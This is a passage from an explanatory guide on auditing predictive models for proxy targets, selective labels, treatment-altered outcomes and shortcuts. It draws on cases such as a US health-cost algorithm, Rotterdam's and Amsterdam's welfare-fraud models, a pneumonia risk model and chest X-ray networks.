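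The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The replication makes it less likely that the original result came from one hospital's unusual patients or billing, although it relied on data that the company controlled.

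### The target audit

Two of the study's authors, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, helped turn its method into a general procedure in Chicago Booth's playbook. Its main steps are as follows:

1. Name the ideal target by asking which decision the score informs. In the playbook's example, a manager says only that the software predicts "risk". After more questions, it emerges that her team uses it to find patients whose health is likely to get worse.
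2. Name the actual target, the exact variable that the model predicts. Users often don't know it. In the example, the reviewer finds it in the developer's promotional material, and it is the patient's healthcare costs over the next year.
3. Choose the groups to compare, such as racial groups, rural and urban patients, or speakers of different languages.
4. Sort people by score, and check whether those with equal scores have the same average on the actual target in each group.
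5. Repeat the check with the best available measure of the ideal target.

With Y* for the ideal target, as before, the last step looks for a gap at each score s:

gap(s) = E[Y* | score = s, group A] − E[Y* | score = s, group B]

Here E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". If the gap is close to zero at every score, people with the same score have about the same average need in both groups. The decision threshold deserves the closest attention because a gap there changes who gets help.

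The two checks together help locate the fault. If the groups differ on the actual target, the model is predicting that target badly for one of them. Chicago Booth's example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. It targets the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, probably because its developers used mostly White patients. Better data could fix that. If the groups match on the actual target but differ on the ideal one, as in the health-cost study, more data of the same kind will not help.

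Measuring Y* is the hard part, since developers usually adopt a proxy because they lack a direct measure. The playbook recommends checking whether several imperfect measures agree. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it may miss some in patients who have trouble getting appointments. Blood pressure readings don't depend on a diagnosis, but they also exist only for patients who attend appointments. If Black patients in the health-cost study were less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap in health was wider than the researchers measured.

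For some decisions, another test works better than comparing averages at equal scores. Emergency departments use a triage score that depends partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. Quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, but missing a heart attack can be fatal. For this kind of decision, Chicago Booth recommends concentrating on how many critical patients the score misses in each group. Doctors and nurses at one medical centre listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers looked for those conditions in the records. The existing score caught them much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

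The playbook lists similar mismatches elsewhere in medicine. Clinics want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their records of missed appointments also include patients who could not get there. Software meant to find new cases of heart failure predicts whether a doctor will enter the billing code for it. Models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays learn to match radiologists' readings, and radiologists miss some causes of pain that affect underserved patients.

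### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 600 patients, A and B. In each group, 100 patients have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to six, so the groups have equal needs. The hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on patients in group A but $1,500 on those in group B, who live further away and come in less often.

| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost in group A | Yearly cost in group B |
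|---|---|---|
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

The care programme has 300 places, and the hospital fills them using a model that predicts costs perfectly. The places go to the patients costing $12,000, $10,000 and $9,000, of whom 200 are from group A and 100 from group B. If the hospital had ranked patients by their number of conditions and drawn lots to break ties, each group would have received about 150 places. Under the current ranking, another 100 places would go to group A's patients with four conditions ahead of group B's patients with five.

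In the audit, reviewers can see the problem at any score the groups share. Among patients with a predicted cost of $6,000, those in group A have three conditions and those in group B have four, a gap of −1. When reviewers compare actual costs instead, they find no gap, because both sets of patients cost exactly $6,000.

As with the council's damp complaints, no test of accuracy on the recorded target could have found the problem. If group B's patients were healthier than the table shows, so that everyone with a $6,000 bill had three conditions, the model's ranking would be fair. But the bills and the predictions would be the same, so its accuracy would still be perfect. Measuring accuracy separately for each group wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model is perfectly accurate for both groups in both cases.

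### When more information makes a model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding predictors can make a model worse when its target is a proxy. Developers often include every predictor they have because they expect useful ones to improve the model and useless ones to do no harm.

In the hospital example, suppose the model's only input is the number of conditions. It cannot distinguish the groups, so it predicts their average cost of $1,750 per condition. These predictions are wrong for every patient, but they rank patients exactly by need. If last year's costs are added as a second input, the model can predict next year's costs perfectly, because last year's costs reveal who gets less care, but it again gives group A twice as many places.

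The general result compares two models that predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow. The simple model uses the predictors X, and the complex model uses X and an additional predictor Z. Written with Y* for the true outcome, the proof by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues comes down to this difference in average squared error:

error of complex − error of simple = E[Var(complex prediction | X)] − 2 E[Cov(complex prediction, Y* | X)]

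The variance term measures how far Z separates the predictions for people who are alike on X. It can never be negative, so it can only count against the complex model. The covariance term is positive if people with higher predictions also tend to have higher true outcomes. If the covariance is zero or negative, Z cannot improve the model's predictions of Y*. Even if the covariance is positive, Z makes the predictions worse when the covariance is on average less than half the variance.

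A simpler rule applies when the complex prediction is linear in Z, meaning that among people with the same values of X, the prediction changes by a fixed amount for each unit of Z. Developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same values of X, Z rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse.

In the paper's main example, courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but risk models predict whether the police will arrest that person again. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little direct influence on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise that person's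 risk score when it should lower it.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county to study whether leaving out location improves predictions of reoffending. Nobody can observe every crime people commit, so the researchers simulated future offending under different assumptions. Leaving out location improved the predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. Including location was better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice therefore depends on which assumption is true, which the simulations cannot establish.

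The health-cost study allowed a firmer test because its data included a measure of need. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, using an artificial version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 predictors, including demographic details and past spending, and the other used 128, all about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and also selected more Black patients.

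These results qualify the advice in Chicago Booth's playbook, which tells developers to worry about the target and not the inputs, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs are. The inputs can determine how much of that bias the model reproduces. Removing some of them is useful when a hospital has no better target, for example because it bought the software and cannot obtain other data. But this is not a safe general rule, because more inputs help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to them.

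### Drawing how a proxy arises

To apply the rule about extra predictors, a developer has to know how each one relates to Y*, but the data usually don't contain Y*. The developer therefore needs an explicit theory of how the records came about. Guerdan and colleagues show how to write this theory as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects.

Their diagram contains the recorded facts X, the ideal target Y*, the proxy Y and the decision D. It also contains Z (used differently above), which is anything the human decision-maker knew but the model does not, such as a test result that only the doctor saw. X and Z both influence D, and in many settings D then influences both Y* and Y.

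Those last two arrows can work in opposite directions. Enrolling a patient in a care programme may improve their health while raising the cost of their care. The patient will then look needier by cost and less needy by health in the next year's records. An audit could mistake this effect for a fault in the model, so Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures. Decisions can also determine whether anyone records an outcome, which causes separate problems. Neither complication arises when the decision cannot affect the answer, as when software estimates the calories in a photographed meal.

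Guerdan and colleagues also divide model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how to approximate Y* from the available records. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that approximation. Teams that use whichever column is readily available assume that Y equals Y*. A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval similarly assumes that what users approve of is good for them.

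Held-out data cannot test the measurement step, so the paper recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Developers can check whether different people would record the same case the same way, try their method on artificial data for which they know the truth, and see how much the results change under other plausible assumptions. Each of these checks can expose a bad proxy, but none proves that a proxy is sound.

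### The British liver score

A target can also be wrong because it covers too short a period. Since 2018, the United Kingdom has offered many donated livers to named patients according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival after receiving the offered liver, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

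Seven patient groups argued in April 2025 that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people, who may live for decades with a new liver. Their argument appears in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties.

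Suppose a 35-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older patient 11. A system that counted only the first five years would rank the older patient first, because the older patient would gain four years in that period and the younger patient two.

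The response also quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, who found that the score predicts greater benefit as patients get older. Some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

The charities' evidence about the cause is weaker than the health-cost study's, because they reasoned from the design of the score and did not recalculate it over a longer period. They also raised a separate concern about how much weight the score gives to age. The five-year limit leaves out the later years that younger patients would gain, but older patients score higher only if the score also estimates that they would die sooner without a transplant. That estimate could be right or wrong. Recalculating the same patients' scores over ten or twenty years, with the rest of the method unchanged, would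 help to separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the estimate.

The health service can point to the scheme's aims, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives as more years of life from each donated liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The charities accept that fewer people now die while waiting, and that the designers chose a five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data. Allen, Taylor and colleagues' *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the developers built the survival models from the national transplant registry, then simulated the allocation of livers to patients whose data had not been used to build them. That was a sensible check on the models, but a score that stops at five years cannot measure what patients gain afterwards, however well it performs on new cases.

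The review accepted much of the critics' position. According to PSC Support, a charity that responded to a draft in September 2025, the review recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, and a way for patients to appeal. The charity complained that changes agreed earlier had not been implemented for more than five years. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the study by Attia and colleagues.

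### Who decides what the target should have been?

A defender of the American software could object that the audit is circular. The researchers decided that the model should have predicted need, chose a measure of it, and faulted the model for predicting something else. Perhaps the buyers wanted to predict costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost "reasonable", since the programme aimed at least partly to save money. It was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Health, by contrast, has no single agreed measure. Chicago Booth says that an ideal target reflects a system of values, so data alone cannot settle what it should be.

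The researchers judged the system against the manufacturer's own stated goal, which was to identify patients with complex health needs. Their finding does not depend much on how they defined need, since the chronic conditions and the laboratory results supported the same conclusion.

Total cost was also a doubtful target for a buyer who cared only about money. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on other services, such as primary care. A buyer hoping for savings should therefore have wanted to know which patients had avoidable costs. A model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the total-cost model did, and 21.0 percent of the patients it selected were Black, compared with 14.1 percent for the total-cost model. Total cost therefore looks like the wrong target on either view of the programme's purpose, although the repair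 would differ.

Sometimes a model that predicts patients' costs is predicting the intended target. An insurer that uses the model to set next year's budget wants to predict costs, and the model works well for that purpose. If a hospital knowingly chose to give places to expensive patients ahead of sicker ones, the model did what the hospital intended, and critics should challenge the hospital's objective instead of calling the target a technical error. Reviewers can usually tell whether the target was intended only from contracts and other documents written before anyone complained.

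Need may not be the right target either. The American programme was based on the assumption that the sickest patients would gain the most from extra care, but some may be too ill for it to help. The British score was designed to estimate benefit directly, and its reviewers now want to give more weight to need. To find out who gains most from a care programme, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without a place, ideally by assigning some of the places at random.

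## How do reviewers find what the training data left out?

Hospital records show how a patient fared with a place in a care programme or without one, but never both. Similar gaps arise wherever earlier decisions determined which outcomes people could record. Reviewers check for three in particular:

- Selective labels: nobody learned the outcome in cases that earlier decision-makers passed over. Reviewers check a sample of those cases, or compare decision-makers who made different choices.
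- Treatment effects: the outcome is on file, but treatment changed it. Reviewers look for known dangers that a model scores as safe, then find out what care those people received.
- Thin records: the data include too few members of a group for a model to learn from. Reviewers compare the make-up of the training data with that of the population.

### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

Suppose a welfare office wants to predict which recipients are getting more money than they should. Y is 1 if a person is overpaid and 0 if not, X is what the office has on file about them, and D is 1 if a caseworker has investigated them. The office knows Y only where D = 1. Among people with the same X, the true rate of overpayment is a mixture:

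P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | X, D=1) · P(D=1 | X) + P(Y=1 | X, D=0) · P(D=0 | X)

The office can estimate everything on the right except P(Y=1 | X, D=0), the rate among people nobody investigated. A model trained on the office's files learns P(Y=1 | X, D=1), which equals the true rate only if, among people with the same X, caseworkers chose whom to investigate for reasons unrelated to Y. This condition often fails because caseworkers act on information missing from the file, such as a neighbour's tip.

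Say the office has 10,000 recipients, half living alone and half sharing a home, and 10 percent of each group are overpaid. Caseworkers have investigated 500 people in each group. They randomly picked the people living alone and found that 50 were overpaid. They used neighbours' tips, which were often right, to pick the people sharing a home, and found that 250 were overpaid. A model trained on these 1,000 cases will rate sharing a home as five times as risky as living alone, although the true rates are the same. Testing the model on held-out cases won't expose the mistake, since those cases come from the same investigations.

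### Bounds and random checks

Before anyone does new checks, reviewers can work out how wrong the existing figures could be. Of the 5,000 people who share a home, 250 are known to be overpaid, and the status of 4,500 is unknown. The group's overpayment rate could therefore be anywhere from 5 percent, if none of the 4,500 are overpaid, to 95 percent, if all of them are.

That range narrows if tips pick out people who are more likely than average to be overpaid, as they presumably do. The rate among the other 4,500 should then be no higher than 50 percent, so the overall rate for people sharing a home should be between 5 and 50 percent. The random sample gives a rate of about 10 percent for people living alone. Since this is within the range for people sharing a home, the records do not establish that sharing a home matters.

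To settle the question, the office has to investigate some of the people it would otherwise ignore. Suppose it picks 300 of the 4,500 at random and finds that 17 are overpaid. That suggests about 255 of the 4,500 are overpaid. Adding the 250 already known gives 505, or 10.1 percent of the group. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is probably between 8 and 13 percent, which is enough to reject the model's fivefold difference.

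Random checks have a cost, because most of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In some settings nobody could justify them.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied judges' decisions to jail defendants or release them before trial. Researchers can observe new crimes only by the defendants who were released, and a court can't release defendants at random to find out which of them would commit crimes. The study instead used differences between lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because courts assigned cases more or less by chance.

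In an invented example of such a comparison, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 70 commit a new crime. The lenient judge releases 900. A reviewer sets aside the 100 of those 900 that the model rates as riskiest, as if the court had jailed them. The behaviour of the remaining 800 is on record. If 60 of them committed a new crime, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

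This comparison can test only a policy stricter than the lenient judge's, because nobody knows what the 100 people that judge jailed would have done if released. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at choosing whom to jail first, since any such advantage would improve the model's results.

In one of the study's simulations, following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The jailing figure requires estimating how people jailed by judges would have behaved if released, and that estimate has to come from similar defendants who went free.

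Judges may also care about outcomes that a model doesn't predict, such as violent crime or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked each category of crime and found reductions in all of them. They also found that the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. But these results come from simulations, and a real judge might ignore the model's advice or follow it selectively.

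Later work suggests that the decisions behind such records contain consistent errors as well as random ones. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to a Courthouse News report on his study. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues refined researchers' rules of thumb for dealing with selective labels and tried the new techniques on a criminal justice system.

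### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model trained on labels from past investigations to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Each year, the city referred about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people for investigation. Some only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

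Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model in 2023. According to the version republished by the Pulitzer Center, they obtained the model and its training data under freedom-of-information laws. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally left real records in the code of some charts it sent.

The model used 315 facts about each person in 500 decision trees, each up to nine questions deep. It was trained to predict whether an earlier investigation had ended in a label of "fraud", which covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. About half the people in the training data had that label, but when the city picked recipients at random, it found a violation in only about 21 percent of cases.

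Selective labels would produce that difference. Some people had entered the data through random samples, but others came from anonymous tips or from themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city also added people the model had selected, so the model's selections influenced later training data. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical example in which tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations do, and women more often enter the data through tips. The model would then associate being a woman with fraud.

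The journalists ran counterfactual tests to find out which facts changed the scores. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to pass the threshold for investigation. When the journalists did the same for language skills, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to pass it as people with good Dutch.

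These tests show that gender and language affected the scores, because nothing else differed between the copies. The scores could still have been accurate, since the groups might really have had different rates of violations. To find out, the journalists needed to compare scores with outcomes, preferably among people the city had picked at random. But the city withheld the outcomes for privacy reasons, and the journalists did not know which people were in the random sample.

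The evidence on overall accuracy is clearer. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing."

### Groups with too few records

Reviewers could also find by counting that Rotterdam's training data had too few young people. People under 27 made up about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have contained about 880 of them rather than 52. Yet age affected the scores more than any other fact, nearly three times as much as the next most important one, and younger people scored higher.

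Even if those 52 people had been a random sample, an estimate of their rate of violations could easily be off by 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a sample of 880. Dividing them into smaller groups, such as mothers and childless women, would leave only a handful in each. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the 52 made up 0.4 percent of the data, and a model could be wrong about all of them and barely lose accuracy.

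Training data can include a group in the right numbers and still have poor records for it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) gives reviewers eleven questions for detecting this and other problems. Reviewers use some of them to check whether the training data represent the people the model will be used on, whether staff measured the inputs and the target in the same way for every group, and whether values are missing more often for one group than another.

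The researchers applied the checklist to four common models that predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Other teams had tested all four on new populations, but none had compared the models' performance for Black and White patients. A checklist can help a reviewer notice that a comparison like this is missing, but someone still has to do the comparison.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

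Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted to avoid repeating earlier failures, including the national childcare-benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Caseworkers in the city read each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators. Amsterdam wanted the model to take over this screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more real problems.

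According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used only 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. But the cases were unrepresentative, as in Rotterdam. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

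Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on about eleven months of recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model depended on how reviewers measured its mistakes:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
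| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last measure its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. No correction can equalise all these measures when the groups differ in the share of members who need investigating. The table's figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. Both rates are far above 7 percent, so these were not typical applicants, and the difference between the groups could be real or come from how people got into the data.

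To spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each nationality group who were wrongly flagged. The data scientists did this by changing the weight of past cases in training. Among applicants who had needed investigating, they raised the weight of those with a Western nationality and lowered the weight of the rest. They did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

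Reweighting changes how much each past case counts, but it can't add applicants whom caseworkers never sent to investigators. It also addressed only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found the original model was already more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed attention. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

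The model had learned from data in which half the cases needed investigating, so its threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess flags. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting alone cannot account for the change, since the model had already passed its test before the pilot. The new applicants may have been different, or investigators may have judged them differently. Part of the difference may also have been chance, because there were so few applications.

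It is also unclear whether the city had caseworkers' decisions to compare the results with. The Pulitzer Center says caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot. If so, nobody can say whether caseworkers would have treated these applicants more fairly. Lighthouse's audit is also weaker because the city ran the tests itself, to protect applicants' privacy, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

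Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He and others had wanted about one more year to refine it. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

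### Outcomes changed by treatment

A model can also be misleading when every outcome is recorded. In the mid-1990s, researchers in an American project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One model produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

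The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death matched the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, the patients with asthma would have been in much greater danger.

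Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 asthma patients would die at home and 5 in 100 die with intensive care, while 11 in 100 other patients die under ordinary care. The records contain only the two death rates under hospital care, so a model trained on them scores asthma patients as safer than average. The admission decision depends on the death rate at home, which is not in the data. A hospital that followed the model would send asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

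The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could read. The researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody had found, for example if pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each fact a single weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

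Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with a more accurate model that people could still read. They used records of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died, and 46 facts about each. The model adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The model had ten such pairs. A doctor can look at each curve.

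Readability did not make the model less accurate on this dataset. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived. The new model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read.

The new model again scored asthma as protective. It also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said this needed further investigation. The explanation for asthma is stronger because the researchers knew how hospitals usually treated patients with asthma.

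The researchers could repair the asthma curve by deleting it or by having a doctor redraw it. Deleting it would make the model treat an asthma patient like anyone else with the same test results, which would still understate the patient's risk. To redraw it, the doctor would have to estimate that risk from knowledge outside the data. No test on the existing records could confirm the new curve, because asthma patients did well in those records.

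Whether the original curve was a fault depends on the decision the model is used for, as with the health-cost model. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under the care patients normally get.

### Finding out when a gap arose

Once reviewers have found a gap, they use data lineage to find out when it entered the data and who could have noticed it. Data lineage is the record of where each row and column came from, who collected them and why, any changes made to them, and which versions of a model used them. Reviewers trace the affected records to their source, identify the first model trained on them, and look for the earliest document from which someone could have recognised the problem.

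In Rotterdam, internal documents gave both the share of fraud labels in the training data and the fraud rate in the random sample. Comparing the two could have shown that the training data were unrepresentative. The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script, and its handbook for data scientists did not mention it.

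The city said its internal auditors had examined the model and found that the developers had thought carefully about avoiding bias, according to answers to the Dutch parliament published on the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen. For example, the auditors said the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. But gender, which Dutch equal-treatment law also protects, was an input in both the 2017–2018 and the 2020–2021 versions. The Rotterdam Court of Audit later warned that fluency in Dutch could stand in for ethnic origin. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors reported their findings, two years before the journalists published theirs.

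Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases before launch by examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the warnings about language required only a list of the inputs, not outcome data. The skewed labels were harder to spot from such a list because it doesn't show how people came to be in the dataset. A reviewer could have compared the labels from each source if the dataset had included a column recording whether each person came from a random sample, a tip, a themed investigation or the model.

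In Rotterdam's records, many recipients had the code "0" for the language they spoke, and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. The model flagged these people more often than others.

Amsterdam documented its system more openly, but reviewers would still have to check what it published. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of Smart Check, lists the data sources and the impact assessments. It also states that the model could identify applications worth investigating better than staff could. The pilot contradicted this claim, but the entry still included it in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended. The entry leaves the system's start date blank and says the pilot ran from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says June to August.

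### Gaps that existing records cannot fill

Reviewers can often correct for uneven selection if every kind of person had some chance of being selected and the records include the reasons for the choice. Suppose caseworkers investigated one in ten people who live alone and one in two who share a home, choosing at random within each group. Reviewers can restore the balance by counting each investigated person who lives alone five times as heavily as each one who shares a home. If caseworkers never investigated anyone living alone, reviewers have no records of that group to weight. Generating artificial records from the same data does not help, because they reproduce its gaps.

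The only remedy then is to collect new data. Rotterdam could have randomly selected more recipients under 27 to investigate. A city that wants to separate fraud from honest mistakes could have staff reread old case files, if investigators recorded enough detail to tell the two apart.

New data on asthma patients with pneumonia would require sending some of them home to see how many died, and Caruana (2017) notes in his slides that collecting such data would be unethical. Researchers could instead look for places where some patients missed intensive care for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of beds, but they would need enough cases and good grounds to believe the patients were otherwise alike.

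The researchers found another gap in the same pneumonia data only when they looked at the curves. Staff had entered the heart rate as 0 for 91 percent of patients, meaning that they had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes almost every healthy adult, and Caruana and colleagues could not say what risk a model should predict there.

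## How do reviewers tell a wrong target from a shortcut or a changed world?

Suppose the council's inspectors keep finding dry flats at the top of their list, and no gap in the records explains it. The contractor may have chosen the wrong target, complaints instead of damp. The model may rely on a shortcut, such as old boilers. Or the world may have changed since training, perhaps because new tenants have moved in or the council has insulated half of its blocks. These explanations differ in when the harm would have begun and how the model's measured accuracy would have behaved.

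| Explanation | When the harm starts | Accuracy on the recorded target | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The first day of use | Stays high | Compare scores with a better measure of the ideal target |
| Shortcut | Wherever the cue is missing or means something else | High on held-out cases, lower where the cue fails | Remove or edit the cue |
| Changed world | After some event, or gradually | Falls over time at the same site | Compare the same model on old and new cases |

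These patterns are only a guide, because the explanations can overlap. If the council replaces the boilers, accuracy will fall as it would in a changed world, but the damp has not changed. Only the shortcut has stopped working. Reviewers can tell a failed shortcut from a changed world by training a second model without the suspect cue. If the second model stays accurate while the original declines, the original's reliance on the cue is the likelier cause. If both decline equally, reviewers should look for a change that affects any model.

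### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the ranking measure Caruana and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

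About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore have scored 0.861 without any information about the lungs. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, because hospitals use different machines and their technicians place different metal markers beside the patient.

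That showed that the shortcut was available and would have improved the model's predictions. To test whether it affected the results, the researchers resampled the training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both institutions or ten times as common at one of them. The imbalance raised scores on held-out images from those institutions but not on images from Indiana. This is better evidence that the model used the shortcut than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 alone, because Indiana's patients and diagnoses may have differed in other ways.

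Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers often took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, which made a network even more likely to learn the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks did very well on images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. They then used a second kind of network to redraw positive images as negative and negative images as positive. Some of the changes it made were to text markers and borders, which have nothing to do with the disease.

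Newer networks can detect cues that no radiologist would think to look for. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025) found that networks could predict a patient's type of insurance from an X-ray showing no disease, with an AUC of about 0.67. The signal is weak, and the paper does not show that any diagnostic model uses it. But insurance is related to income and access to care, so the signal might help a model trained on past diagnoses to predict them.

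### External data, masking and editing

Reviewers have three main ways to test for a shortcut, and each can mislead.
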